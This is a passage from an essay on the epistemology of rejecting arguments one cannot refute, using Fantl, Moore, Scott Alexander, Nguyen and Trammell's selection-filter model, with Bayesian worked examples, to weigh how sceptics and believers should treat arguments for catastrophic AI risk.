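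The experiments give a sceptic more reason to worry about when she rejects arguments than about whether she can reject them. Porot and Mandelbaum argue that because rejection takes effort, people mostly do it when they feel their beliefs are under attack, and that they become more suspicious the more they cherish the belief. If they are right, a committed sceptic about AI risk would examine MIRI's four steps closely but barely examine a weak reply to them, while a committed believer would do the opposite. Each might understand the argument and still trust or distrust it for a poor reason.

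## Can it be rational to reject an argument in which you find no flaw?

A reader who finds nothing wrong with the four steps cannot justify her distrust by pointing to a faulty one. John Stuart Mill thought that someone in her position should suspend judgement. In *On Liberty* (1859), he wrote that a person who cannot refute the reasons on the opposite side "has no ground for preferring either opinion".

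Everyone breaks Mill's rule sometimes. Here is a proof that 1 equals 0:

1. Let a = 1 and b = 1, so that a = b.
2. Multiply both sides by a: a² = ab.
3. Subtract b² from both sides: a² − b² = ab − b².
4. Factorise both sides: (a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b).
5. Divide both sides by (a − b): a + b = b.
6. Subtract b from both sides: a = 0. But a = 1, so 1 = 0.

People who have forgotten most of their algebra may not notice that line 5 divides by zero (a − b is zero), but they still shouldn't become less sure that 1 and 0 are different numbers. It is harder to say whether people may also reject an argument in which they find no flaw when its conclusion is seriously disputed.

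### Moore's reversal

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore rejected an argument of Bertrand Russell's much as we reject the proof that 1 equals 0. Russell had argued that nobody can know for certain that the thing in his hand is a pencil, or that another person is conscious. Moore counted four assumptions behind this argument. He found it more certain that he knew these things than that any one of the four assumptions was true, so he concluded that at least one of them was false. Jeremy Fantl, in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018), points out that Moore suspected one in particular, the assumption that induction and analogy never give certain knowledge. But Moore was only "inclined to think" it false, and his reply did not depend on that suspicion.

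Moore could do this because a valid argument shows only that its premises and the denial of its conclusion cannot all be true. Logic does not settle which of them to give up. Russell gave up the certainty about the pencil, and Moore gave up a premise.

The reversal has a price, however. In any valid argument, the probability that the conclusion is false can be no greater than the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false:

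P(not C) ≤ P(not P₁) + P(not P₂) + … + P(not Pₙ)

In a version of the four steps where the conclusion strictly follows, a reader who is 95% sure of each step has doubts that add up to 20 percentage points, so she must think a catastrophe at least 80% likely. If she is instead 90% sure that there will be no catastrophe, her doubts about the steps must add up to at least 90 points, for example 22.5 for each. She doesn't have to know which step is false, but she can't still say that every step is almost certain.

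Arguments have also overturned common sense. We ordinarily think that if Joe's piano recital and Sarah's baseball game happened at the same time, that is true in every frame of reference. According to special relativity, it can be true in one frame and false in another. In *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, Susanna Rinard argues that no observation forced physicists to accept this, because a rival theory, the neo-Lorentzian view, makes the same predictions but holds that one frame is the correct one. Physicists prefer special relativity because it is simpler, and the preference for simpler theories is a philosophical assumption. If that assumption can outweigh common sense, others might too, so Rinard concludes that we have to examine a philosophical argument's premises before we dismiss it.

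A follower of Moore can answer that the belief about simultaneity was never as secure as the belief that one is holding a pencil. That seems right, but it does little to help a sceptic about AI risk. Her belief that machines will not destroy humanity is a forecast about machines nobody has built, so it is much less secure than Moore's belief about his pencil. She can reverse the argument only if she has good grounds for the forecast, and the fact that catastrophe sounds absurd is weak support.

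### What failing to find a flaw tells you

Fantl offers a defence that depends less on the conclusion being obviously false. He calls an argument "apparently flawless" for a person if she has spent time on it, finds each step compelling and cannot say what is wrong with it. He argues that she can sometimes still know that the conclusion is false, even on a controversial topic. Clever people on both sides of a controversy work hard at being persuasive, and at most one side is right, so there must be many persuasive arguments for false conclusions. Anyone who realises this will expect to meet good-looking arguments against things she knows, and evidence that she expected anyway should not move her much. Similarly, one toss that lands heads is hardly a reason to think that a coin is biased, though a thousand heads in a row would be a very good one.

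On this account, a lack of expertise can protect what a person knows. Fantl calls himself "the perfect dupe" for statistical studies that claim to prove the existence of psychic powers. He would expect to find no flaw even in a badly misleading study, so he learns little from finding none. A statistician who finds no flaw should be much more worried, because she would probably have noticed any mistake.

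An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Of 400 arguments for surprising conclusions, 20 (5%) are sound, meaning that their premises are true and their conclusions follow. An amateur and an expert each find no flaw in 95% of the sound arguments. The amateur misses the flaw in half of the unsound ones, while the expert misses it in only 5%.

| | Amateur | Expert |
|---|---|---|
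| Sound arguments that seem flawless (out of 20) | 19 | 19 |
| Unsound arguments that seem flawless (out of 380) | 190 | 19 |
| Chance that a flawless-seeming argument is sound | 9% | 50% |

The amateur's result comes from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(sound | no flaw found) = (0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.09

A MIRI researcher may ask our reader why her t, the probability that the argument is a sound guide, is 0.1 and not 0.5. The reader can answer that t should be about 0.1 for an amateur who fails to find a flaw and about 0.5 for an expert who fails.

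A bad argument can also have a true conclusion. If 3% of unsound arguments do, the conclusion had a 7.85% chance of being true before anyone examined the argument (5% plus 3% of the other 95%). After finding no flaw, the amateur should raise that estimate to 11.8% and the expert to 51.5%. An amateur who distrusts the argument therefore stays close to her original estimate, which was well above zero. Even if she became certain that the argument was unsound, the conclusion would still have a 3% chance of being true.

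The result depends heavily on the starting figure. An amateur who thinks that one in five such arguments is sound should end up at 32%, not 9%. Two people with the same skills can therefore read the same argument, both fail to find a flaw, and still reasonably disagree by a wide margin about how likely it is to be sound. They cannot use the calculation to work out whose starting figure was better.

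The same reasoning should make people cautious about flaws they think they have found. Fantl notes that people tend to see mistakes in arguments against their own views whether or not there are any. Someone who objects to 95% of unsound opposing arguments, but also to 90% of sound ones, learns almost nothing from finding an objection. If she starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the argument is sound, her objection should lower that only to 4.7%.

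### Why an amateur's own reasons may survive

If amateurs are so easy to fool, it seems they should also distrust their reasons for what they already believe. Fantl answers with an example from the philosopher David Christensen. A woman solves a logic puzzle and then learns that she has taken a drug that makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong. She should become much less confident of her answer even if, unknown to her, the drug had no effect and her reasoning was perfect. Fantl thinks a lack of expertise is like the drug, but affects only the kinds of evidence the person is bad at judging. A non-scientist cannot assess a maverick's analysis of climate data, but she can assess what scientists generally report, and her belief that people are warming the planet rests on those reports.

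Critics reply that the evidence a person understands may not be typical of all the evidence. They think she should suspend judgement if she knows there is a great deal she can't follow and has no idea what the experts make of it. In the climate case she does know what the experts make of it, which may be why the example is so convincing.

Fantl's defence also covers fewer AI sceptics than it might appear to. He says that it does not protect a belief that rests only on a lack of evidence for the alternative. Someone who thinks that no mammal has 37 legs, only because nobody has ever seen one, can't dismiss a sighting on the grounds that she herself is an amateur. A sceptic who is calm about AI only because she has never come across a good argument for the danger is in much the same position when she meets one that she can't fault. Fantl is also defending knowledge, and many sceptics don't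 claim to know that all will be well. Sempere, who put the chance of doom at around 10%, did not. Such people can still use Fantl's point about probability, which applies to forecasts as well as to knowledge.

### Learning that you are easy to convince

The amateur in the example misses half of all flaws by assumption, but real people have to find out how often they miss them. The blogger Scott Alexander describes in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* how he did so. When he was young, he read *Ages in Chaos*, in which Immanuel Velikovsky rewrote ancient history, and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct too. When he read the rebuttals of those rebuttals, he felt silly for having doubted Velikovsky. This went on for several more rounds.

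Alexander escaped by reading other cranks. They traced the story of Noah's flood to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation, or giant waves from a meteor strike. Each theory seemed practically proven, but they contradicted one another. If at most one of the four was right, at least three of these convincing arguments were wrong. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should believe professors of archaeology rather than judge the arguments for himself.

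He defends this policy by saying that if false arguments convince him as often as true ones, being convinced is no evidence and he should keep his earlier opinion. The table supports this. If the amateur also found no flaw in 95% of the unsound arguments, she would pass 19 sound ones and 361 unsound ones, and an argument that seemed flawless to her would have a 5% chance of being sound, the same as before she checked it. But Alexander also says that he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that the other person was right. This doesn't follow, because someone who keeps her earlier opinion still gives the conclusion the same chance as before, which in the example was 7.85%.

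Alexander restricts the policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and trusts his own reasoning in most other cases. He evidently doesn't put AI risk in the same category as Velikovsky, since he gave a 33% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). A reader who is unsure whether to trust her own reasoning about AI could repeat his experiment by reading the best arguments on both sides. If MIRI's case for step 3 and Thorstad's criticism of it both seem flawless to her, she has missed a flaw in at least one of them.

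### Long arguments

The economist Tyler Cowen, in a passage Alexander quotes, is especially suspicious of "a nine-part argument based upon eight new conceptual categories". His suspicion is reasonable. If each step has a 5% chance of hiding a mistake that the reader would miss, the chance of at least one such mistake is 19% in four steps and 37% in nine. This risk is in addition to any doubts she already has about the steps.

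Long arguments also tend to draw on more subjects. Fantl argues that the more kinds of evidence and method an argument uses, the more likely it is that a reader lacks the background to judge one of them. To assess the four steps properly, she would need to know how neural networks are trained, how agents choose means to their goals, and how much a very capable system could do in the physical world. Someone who is an expert on one of these subjects may know little about the others.

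However, multiplying the probabilities of the steps can easily give a number that is too low. Multiplying is correct if each probability assumes that the earlier steps are true, as the figures of 0.8 for MIRI's argument did. It goes wrong if people judge each step in isolation and the steps tend to be true or false together. For instance, rapid progress in AI would make companies more likely to build systems more capable than people, and would leave them less time to learn how to control those systems or to prepare defences. Suppose that rapid and slow progress are equally likely, and that three steps each have a probability of 0.9 if progress is rapid and 0.3 if it is slow, but are otherwise independent. Each step then has an overall probability of 0.6, and multiplying gives 0.6³, or about 22%. But the chance that all three hold is the average of 0.9³ and 0.3³, or about 38%.

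Multiplying also gives the probability of only one story. There may be other routes to a catastrophe, such as people using AI to make weapons, or governments gradually handing over decisions they can't take back. If the story in the argument has a 10% chance, and three other independent routes have a 5% chance each, the chance that at least one happens is about 23%. In the formula for partial distrust, these other routes count toward b, the probability of catastrophe if the argument is not a sound guide.

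Finally, a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into more steps. Four steps at 0.8 each give a combined probability of 41%, while ten give 11%. If the ten steps describe the same events in more detail, each should have a higher probability than the broader steps did. A sceptic who still assigns 0.8 to each lowers her estimate without having learned anything about AI.

### The dogmatism paradox

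Permission to reject arguments without refuting them could become permission to ignore all contrary evidence. The philosopher Saul Kripke devised a paradox that seems to justify ignoring it. If I know that Tom stole the book, then any evidence that he didn't must be misleading. I should disregard evidence I know is misleading. So once I know something, I can disregard any later evidence against it.

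Gilbert Harman proposed what became the standard solution: new evidence can make me lose the knowledge that was supposed to let me ignore it. I may know today that any evidence of Tom's innocence would be misleading. But if a witness tomorrow places him in another town, I may no longer know that he stole the book or, therefore, that the witness's evidence is misleading.

Fantl thinks this is consistent with his own view because the witness is a surprise. He gives the example of a patient whose surgeon tells her she has a broken bone in her wrist. Later, in the office of her employer's doctor, she sees her X-ray with a note that reads "No visible fracture". She has no skill at reading X-rays, but she should still lose confidence, because she did not expect such an X-ray to exist. She would not need to if she had known all along that the company doctor would produce something to mislead her.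 In the same way, a sceptic who has known for years that clever people argue for doom need not be troubled by one more clever essay, but she has to take notice if an experiment has a result she would have bet against.

Some critics complain that this view encourages people to avoid surprises. If a woman knows that George Washington was the first American president and hears that a panel of historians is about to deny it on television, it seems that she could protect her knowledge by changing the channel. But learning that historians are prepared to deny it already gives her some surprising evidence, so she ought to be less sure than she was even if she doesn't watch.

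### Ballantyne and McCormick

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne agrees that people can sometimes dismiss an argument they cannot fault, but doubts they can do so as often as Fantl thinks. In one of Ballantyne's examples, you studied an economic question carefully fifteen years ago and have been too busy to follow it since. A quick search now turns up hundreds of articles you haven't read. Your old reasons still look good to you, but Ballantyne thinks you can no longer rationally rely on them unless they were close to conclusive. Fantl replies that people can have very strong support for a belief while knowing only a little of the literature. For example, they know that the Holocaust happened, even though there is a great deal of denialist writing they haven't read. The example is convincing, but few beliefs about the future of AI have such strong support.

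Ballantyne also thinks it odd that ignorance should be an advantage. An expert who found the argument flawless would have to change her mind, at least a little. An amateur who knows this can hardly be comfortable thinking she is entitled to her opinion only because she never did the work. Fantl answers that the amateur, unlike the expert, has the excuse that she couldn't tell if the argument was misleading.

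The numbers support Fantl here. After failing to find a flaw, the amateur in the example thinks there is a 9% chance that the argument is sound. If an expert then checked it independently, there would be only a 13% chance that the expert would find no flaw either, so the amateur should not act as though an expert had already cleared the argument. She should raise her estimate to about 66% if the expert does find no flaw, and lower it to about 0.5% if the expert finds one. Her excuse for rejecting the argument lasts only until she hears from someone better qualified, and she has a good reason to ask.

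Another of Ballantyne's objections is harder to answer. Some of the beliefs that Fantl wants to protect rest on a feeling that they are obviously true. Ballantyne points out that such a feeling is reliable only if experience has trained it, and an amateur's experience of an obscure subject has not. Some things, such as the wrongness of certain cruel acts, do seem to be obvious even to people who have never studied ethics, but those people have a lifetime of experience with cruelty and kindness. Because nobody has any experience of machines more capable than people, a reader's feeling that the idea of a catastrophe is silly is very weak evidence about whether it will happen.

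Fantl also argues that people often should not engage at all with arguments they know to be misleading, partly because someone who listens without any willingness to be persuaded will often have to hide it. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, thinks that such conversations can be honest. She imagines a friend who loses his job, spends months at home online and begins to repeat the claims of the conspiracy theory QAnon. She could try to understand how he came to believe them without pretending that he might convert her, just as one can talk to a heroin user without pretending to be open to the benefits of heroin. Fantl has replied that this is possible but requires an unusual kind of charm, because the friend will want an answer to each of his claims. An AI sceptic who has no answer can at least say so and add that she remains unconvinced.

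### The cost of missing true warnings

Anyone who distrusts surprising arguments will sometimes distrust a sound one. The amateur in the example meets 19 sound arguments that she cannot fault. If she takes seriously only conclusions she considers more likely than not, she will ignore all 19. Alexander acknowledges this drawback in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He thinks that people who never learn to distrust persuasive arguments are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong.

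One way to reduce the harm is to separate belief from action. The amateur gives the conclusion a probability of 11.8%, which is far too low for her to believe it but far too high to ignore if the conclusion is that many people may die. Householders insure against fires that are much less likely. Her distrust of the argument may justify her in saying that she doesn't expect a catastrophe, but it doesn't give her a reason to oppose inexpensive precautions.

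It would also help to avoid rules that reject arguments because of their subject. Many people dismiss warnings about AI because earlier predictions of doom were wrong. Fantl considers a general strategy of this sort, the "here-we-go-again" induction. It would, for example, let people discount a new argument for a racist conclusion because scholars have debunked so many old ones. He hopes that some limited version can work, but worries that the same reasoning would have us give up science, since past scientific theories have often turned out to be false. Predictions of human extinction raise a further problem. If one had come true, nobody would be here to record it, so anyone who looks back will always find that they have all failed.

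### An unproven danger is not a proof of safety

It is a mistake to conclude, after rejecting the argument for catastrophe, that there is nothing to worry about. Alexander calls a version of this mistake the "safe uncertainty fallacy", in which someone reasons that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He accuses Cowen of this fallacy. Cowen had written that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, that nobody can foresee those of AI, and that an AI catastrophe is a distant possibility, like every other imaginable future. Cowen concluded that we should "take the plunge".

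*MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* considers three ways in which Cowen might get from uncertainty to safety, and tests them on an imaginary hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching the earth. One is that very few things have ever threatened to kill everyone, so the chance must be low. But nobody knows which past events to count. The estimated rate is about 0% if we count major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, none of which has wiped out humanity, and about 100% if we count the arrivals of more intelligent human species, which by Alexander's count have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times.

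Another way is to list a hundred things that might happen and give each a 1% chance. The aliens might be missionaries, or scientists, or might only want to buy uranium. Alexander objects that the possibilities on such a list are not equally likely, and that one could make the estimated danger as small as one liked by adding more of them. The last way is to treat anything unproven as having no chance. He recalls that early in the coronavirus pandemic, doctors reassured people that there was no evidence the virus could spread between humans, when nobody had yet done a study.

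Alexander's own rule is not much better. He says someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But a person who has no idea whether AI will ruin us, enrich us or change very little can't give each of these 50%, because the total would be 150%. Complete ignorance does not imply any particular probability, high or low.

A careful sceptic could use one of Cowen's points. He says it is easier to tell a story in which everything falls apart than one in which everything holds together, so people who argue about the future for long enough may talk themselves into pessimism. If he is right, the sceptic has a reason to lower t. But b remains however low t goes, and the sceptic needs a separate reason to think that b is small.

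She should also be as wary of that reason as she was of the argument for catastrophe. Suppose an engineer calculates that a machine has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster, and there is a 1% chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake. If the true risk given such a mistake is 5%, the overall risk is about one in two thousand. That is five hundred times the engineer's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the reassuring calculation is wrong.

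## How much should it matter who makes an argument and who accepts it?

A reader who cannot tell whether an argument is sound can still look at who is making it, what they stand to gain and whom they have convinced. On the textbook view, she shouldn't need to, because an argument, unlike testimony, gives her reasons she can check herself. A geologist's case for drilling in a field would, on this view, be just as good if the reader had found it unsigned on a park bench.

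### Arguing without trust

The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and several colleagues, including Hugo Mercier, use the term "epistemic vigilance" for the ways people protect themselves from misinformation. People can be vigilant about the source, by asking whether the speaker is competent and honest, or about the content, by asking whether the claim fits what they already know. In a passage that Dutilh Novaes quotes, Mercier claims that arguments let people communicate even when they don't trust each other enough. Someone who doubts a bare assertion can ask for reasons, and if the reasons are good, she can accept the claim without relying on the person who made it. Mathematics comes close to this ideal, because a mathematician who can check every line of a proof can accept it even from a rival she considers a liar.

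Dutilh Novaes replies that people usually need some trust before they will look at the reasons at all. She borrows from social exchange theory, in which sociologists study how people choose whom to deal with when they can't be sure of getting anything worthwhile in return. Someone who listens to an argument spends time and attention in the hope of learning something, and she could always listen to somebody else. If she suspects that the speaker wants to mislead her, she may expect his reasons to be as defective as a dishonest dealer's cars. Dutilh Novaes divides the process into three tiers:

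1. Attention. The hearer has to come across the speaker in the first place. Censorship can prevent this, and so can the number of other people competing for her attention.
2. Choice of partner. Among the people she has noticed, the hearer decides whom to take seriously, partly by how trustworthy they seem.
3. Engagement. Only now does she try to understand the argument and judge whether it is any good.

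Speakers can be at a disadvantage at each tier for reasons unrelated to their arguments. Listeners may never meet members of a marginalised group, may not take them seriously, or may demand stronger reasons from them than from others.

Dutilh Novaes also doubts that hearers can check as much as the textbook view supposes. Someone who says "A, therefore B" asserts A, asserts B, and asserts that A supports B. The hearer may be no better placed to judge whether A supports B than to find out for herself whether Miss Scarlet killed the butler.

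Dutilh Novaes's main example is vaccination. Researchers have found it hard to change hesitant parents' minds with scientific evidence, even though scientists have thoroughly debunked the supposed link between vaccines and autism. Trust seems to matter more. A 2018 review found that people are more likely to get vaccinated if they trust the government, the health system or the person who treats them. She concludes that people who deeply distrust scientists stop engaging with what scientists say.

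The findings fit her model, but they would also fit parents who read the studies, understand them and suspect that drug companies invented the data. Those parents have engaged with the argument and distrust one of its premises, while parents who never opened the studies don't know what its premises are.

### Can people understand a source they distrust?

If distrust always worked as it does for the parents who never opened the studies, it would be a serious problem for separability, because only people who already trusted a speaker would come to understand the speaker's argument.

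A listener can trust a speaker enough to hear his argument without trusting the argument itself. She only has to think he is worth half an hour of her time, and she may trust him less after hearing it.

People also listen to speakers they don't trust at all. Dutilh Novaes accepts this and gives political debates as an example. A barrister studies the other side's case because she will have to answer it in court, and a historian may spend years studying the pamphlets of a movement she despises.

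People can also learn about an argument from someone other than those they distrust. A reader who thinks MIRI's researchers are fanatics can learn about the four steps from Thorstad, who rejects their reasoning, or from Gowers, whom she may admire as a mathematician. Something similar seems to happen with vaccines, since patients who distrust the pharmaceutical industry often still listen to their own doctor.

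So distrust probably makes understanding rarer, though not impossible. Arguing can also reduce trust. Dutilh Novaes cites simulations in which agents who disagreed but initially trusted each other came to trust each other less as they argued. Some philosophers think this can be rational, because if someone you considered as good a judge as yourself says something preposterous, you have a reason to think that he isn't. Others hold that you should move towards his view instead. A stranger who hears from a MIRI researcher that extinction is more than 90% likely may lower her opinion of the researcher and leave before hearing step 1.

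She may then have used her time sensibly, because nobody can read everything, but she has learned nothing about whether the four steps are sound.

### When a speaker's motives matter

Logic textbooks warn against the *ad hominem* fallacy, in which someone rejects an argument because of a fact about the person making it. Suppose a landlord argues against a new property tax in his town because it would raise £2 million a year and cost £3 million to collect. If his figures are right, the tax would lose money, whether or not he would have to pay it. But because he would have to pay it, his neighbours have good reason to ask where he got the £3 million. They can check his subtraction, but they are relying on him for the figure, and he is a less reliable source when he has money at stake.

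Motives also matter when a speaker chooses which evidence to present. If a company runs 20 trials of a useless drug, and each has a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the company publishes only that trial, every number in the report can be correct, and a reader would need to know how many other trials there were to see the problem. Similarly, someone who describes only the experiments in which an AI system misbehaved, or only those in which it behaved well, can mislead people without saying anything false.

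When hearers cannot follow a step in an argument, they have to rely on the speaker's competence as well as the speaker's honesty, so the speaker's record becomes relevant. If a structural engineer's earlier walls are still standing, people have good reason to believe her when she says that a new wall will hold. If she had shown them a calculation that they could follow, they would not need to ask about the other walls.

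It is easy to discount a speaker too heavily. Treating a paid advocate's support for a claim as evidence against it, for example, is usually a mistake. Suppose a hearer thinks a claim is 30% likely to be true. An honest expert would argue for it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so hearing him do so should raise her estimate to 63%. A paid advocate would argue for it in either case, so her estimate should stay at 30%. It should fall only if he would be more likely to argue for the claim when it was false, or if his case is so weak that she concludes there can't be a better one.

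In the dispute about AI, companies profit from selling the technology, and safety organisations raise money by warning about it. Both motives are reasons to check figures and ask about missing evidence. They can also lower t, the reader's confidence that the argument is a sound guide, to the extent that the argument depends on things she can't check. But neither motive is evidence that AI is safe.

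### Distrust taught in advance

People sometimes distrust a speaker because others have told them to. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018), distinguishes two kinds of closed group. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear some relevant voices. Someone whose friends are all professors of aesthetics might learn everything about new opera and miss that her country was sliding into fascism. In an echo chamber, people have learned to distrust outsiders. Members have to share certain core beliefs, including those that justify this distrust.

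Meeting an outsider with good evidence can burst a bubble, because people in a bubble have no particular reason to dismiss him. The same meeting may strengthen an echo chamber. Nguyen imagines a cult leader who teaches that ghosts from Mars control the minds of everyone outside the cult and will call its members lunatics. When outsiders do call them lunatics, the leader's prediction comes true.

The philosopher Endre Begby, in *Evidential Preemption*, studies warnings of this type, in which a speaker tells people about contrary evidence so that it won't sway them later. He thinks these warnings can make people easier to manipulate but also have honest uses. A doctor might warn a patient that he will find websites promising a miracle cure. Begby argues that such a warning can change how people ought to treat the evidence when they encounter it, but *Against Evidential Preemption* (2026) argues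 that these warnings have no epistemic force.

Nguyen says that the cult's members have some reason to trust their leader more once his prediction comes true, but it can't be much of a reason. Outsiders would deny that the ghosts existed whether or not they did, so anybody could have made the prediction. The members' real mistake came earlier, when they accepted the story about the ghosts on the leader's word.

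Fantl's amateur also discounts arguments she expected to meet, but a surprise can still change her mind. The cult's members can't be surprised, because the story about the ghosts explains away anything an outsider could say. A newcomer to AI risk may hear that critics have never engaged with the arguments, or that worried people belong to a cult. Before relying on either warning, she could ask what a critic or a worried person would have to say for it not to apply.

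Nguyen also explains why agreement within a group should count for less the more the group selects its members for the belief they share. If I choose my friends because they believe in the Paleo diet, their unanimous support is no evidence that it works, even if each came to believe in it independently. I would have found the same agreement whether or not the diet worked.

### Do the people who know the case best accept it?

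People who worry about AI often say that sceptics don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found some evidence for this in a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Of these, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind step 3, or had only heard of it. Field also asked about scalable oversight, methods of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with its premises.

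The connection was weak, however. The largest reported correlation between knowing a safety concept and holding one of these opinions was −0.30, so either one statistically accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other. Knowing the concepts was almost unrelated to whether people thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 77% of respondents thought they should be.

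The survey also does not show that learning the concepts made anyone worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. About a tenth of the respondents were safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a fellowship in the subject, and they presumably knew its vocabulary because they had chosen to work on it. Field emailed 1,090 people and estimates that a tenth replied, and people interested in the subject may also have been more likely to reply.

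Field did try to change people's minds. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the technologists Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was an ordinary magazine article about AI that mentioned no threat to humanity. Opinions hardly changed, and the data were not strong enough to show that the warnings had any effect. A short passage can teach only so much, but if ignorance were the main obstacle, one might have expected a larger change.

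It is also unclear who knows the case best. The safety researchers knew somewhat less than the others about ordinary machine learning, including difficult topics such as Markov random fields. If judging step 2 requires knowing in detail how networks learn, and judging step 3 requires knowing the literature on power-seeking, each side can fairly say that the other lacks some of the relevant knowledge.

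### Trammell's filter

The economist Philip Trammell has described how most people who know an argument well could accept it even though most people would reject it if they had to study it. In *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, Noosphere89 (2025) brought Trammell's explanation to the discussion forum LessWrong. Trammell imagines people who come across an unusual claim, such as that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money, and hear a first round of arguments for it. Those who don't find it convincing enough leave. The rest raise their remaining objections and hear a second round in reply, and so on. How convincing a person finds each round depends partly on its real strength and partly on chance.

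Suppose that 1,000 people hear the first of four rounds, and that each round persuades 70% of those who hear it.

| Round | Hear it | Persuaded | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| 2 | 700 | 490 | 210 |
| 3 | 490 | 343 | 147 |
| 4 | 343 | 240 | 103 |

Of the 343 people who hear all four rounds, 240, or 70%, accept the claim. But if 1,000 randomly chosen people all heard every round, only 24% (0.7⁴) would find all four convincing. With ten rounds, 70% of those who heard the last one would still accept the claim, but they would be less than 3% of the people who started.

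The believers in this example would have the same reasons to feel secure even if the claim were false. Of the 760 sceptics, 657 left before the final round, so a believer who tells a sceptic "you haven't heard all the arguments" will usually be right. The sceptics also reject different steps, and 70% of the people who considered each step found it convincing.

It would be more useful to know what proportion of the people who started ended up believing the argument. Suppose there are four rounds of argument, and only people persuaded in one round go on to the next. If a sound argument persuades 80% of its hearers in each round and an unsound one persuades 70%, the acceptance rates in the last round differ by only 10 percentage points. Among everyone who started, 41% end up accepting the sound argument and 24% the unsound one. But nobody records how many people stop halfway through an essay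 about AI risk.

The research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 AI researchers to take part in a survey, and half of those who responded put the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 5% or more. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited but declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the perspective of people who already feared a catastrophe. The survey's results therefore don't include his opinion, although he had relevant expertise.

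The same process can filter people in the other direction. People convinced by the case for catastrophe may decide not to build advanced AI for a living. Field asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. The average was 3.57 in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. A sceptic who says that the people who build AI aren't afraid of it is also relying on a self-selected group.

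### Who stays to the end?

A commenter on *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* objected that Trammell's model makes believers too easy to dissuade. If each new hurdle removes 30% of those who reach it, one more good objection should convert 72 of the 240 believers. Most of us expect committed minorities to be much more stubborn. The commenter thought most people who hold mistaken views reached them through systematic biases, and only a few through a series of unlucky errors.

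This is a fair criticism of the simple version, but a small change answers it. Suppose that each round persuades 90% of the half of the original audience who find this kind of reasoning congenial, and only 50% of the other half. Then 427 people hear the fourth round, and 84% of them accept the claim, compared with 36% of the original thousand. More than nine in ten of the believers come from the congenial half, and another round would remove only about 13% of them. The believers are more stubborn than in the simple version, and their agreement is even less representative of what other people would think.

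People who are drawn to the argument might be more gullible than others, or they might be better at the subject. Noosphere89 points out that in some fields a few people are far more able than the rest. If so, outsiders will struggle to tell whether a small group has understood something important or is mistaken because it selected for people who agree.

Another user, 1a3orn, added that a movement can protect itself from informed criticism by making a bad first impression. If the first round in the original example had persuaded only 20% of the audience, 98 people would have heard the last round, and 29 rather than 103 would have rejected it. 1a3orn compares this to scam emails that promise a fortune in return for an advance payment. The implausible story puts off everyone except the people most likely to pay. A rude leader has a similar effect, because few outsiders bother to read his work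 and his followers can then boast that nobody has refuted it. 1a3orn doesn't think anyone has to plan this, because belief systems with these features are more likely to survive whatever their members intend.

### Bad objections as evidence

Trammell's model explains why few critics have heard every argument, but one can also judge the objections critics do make. Raemon, another LessWrong user, was slow to accept the case for AI risk because clever people might have made it convincing even if it was false. Alexander had much the same worry about ancient history. Over about four years, Raemon read replies by critics, including Robin Hanson, and thought many of them did not understand or address the main points, which made their opinion count for less.

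This is partly right. If the argument had an obvious flaw, able critics would probably have found it by now, so an outsider who reads their criticisms and sees them fail has some evidence for the argument. Noosphere89 agreed that bad criticism is some evidence, but said it can only be weak because the filter is so hard to remove.

Noosphere89's answer seems right, because the filter would produce bad criticism even if the argument were unsound. In the original example, 300 of the 760 sceptics left after the first round. If they write about the subject, they will make the objections that come to mind first, as Gowers did in his conversation with Yudkowsky. Suppose a typical critic would answer badly 90% of the time if the argument were sound and 75% if it were not. A reader who gave the argument a 10% chance of being sound should raise this to about 12% after reading one bad reply. Five bad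 replies would raise it to 22% if the critics had made their mistakes independently, but critics who all left after the first round have probably made the same mistake for the same reason.

She may also be wrong about how bad the replies are. Ballantyne, in *The Fog of Debate*, warns that people easily misjudge what their opponents think and how well they have understood. A critic who repeats a familiar objection may never have heard the standard answer, or he may have heard it years ago and found it too weak to mention, and he could write exactly the same paragraph in either case.

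Raemon has since found some critics who address most of the real points. Raemon thinks none of them has shown that AI is not extremely risky, but some offer other ways of looking at the problem that might change what people should do about it. A reader who wants to know whether the argument survives criticism should start with critics like these. As with the 103 people who heard all four rounds and still said no, a believer can't explain these critics' disagreement by what they haven't heard.

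### People who did not choose to listen

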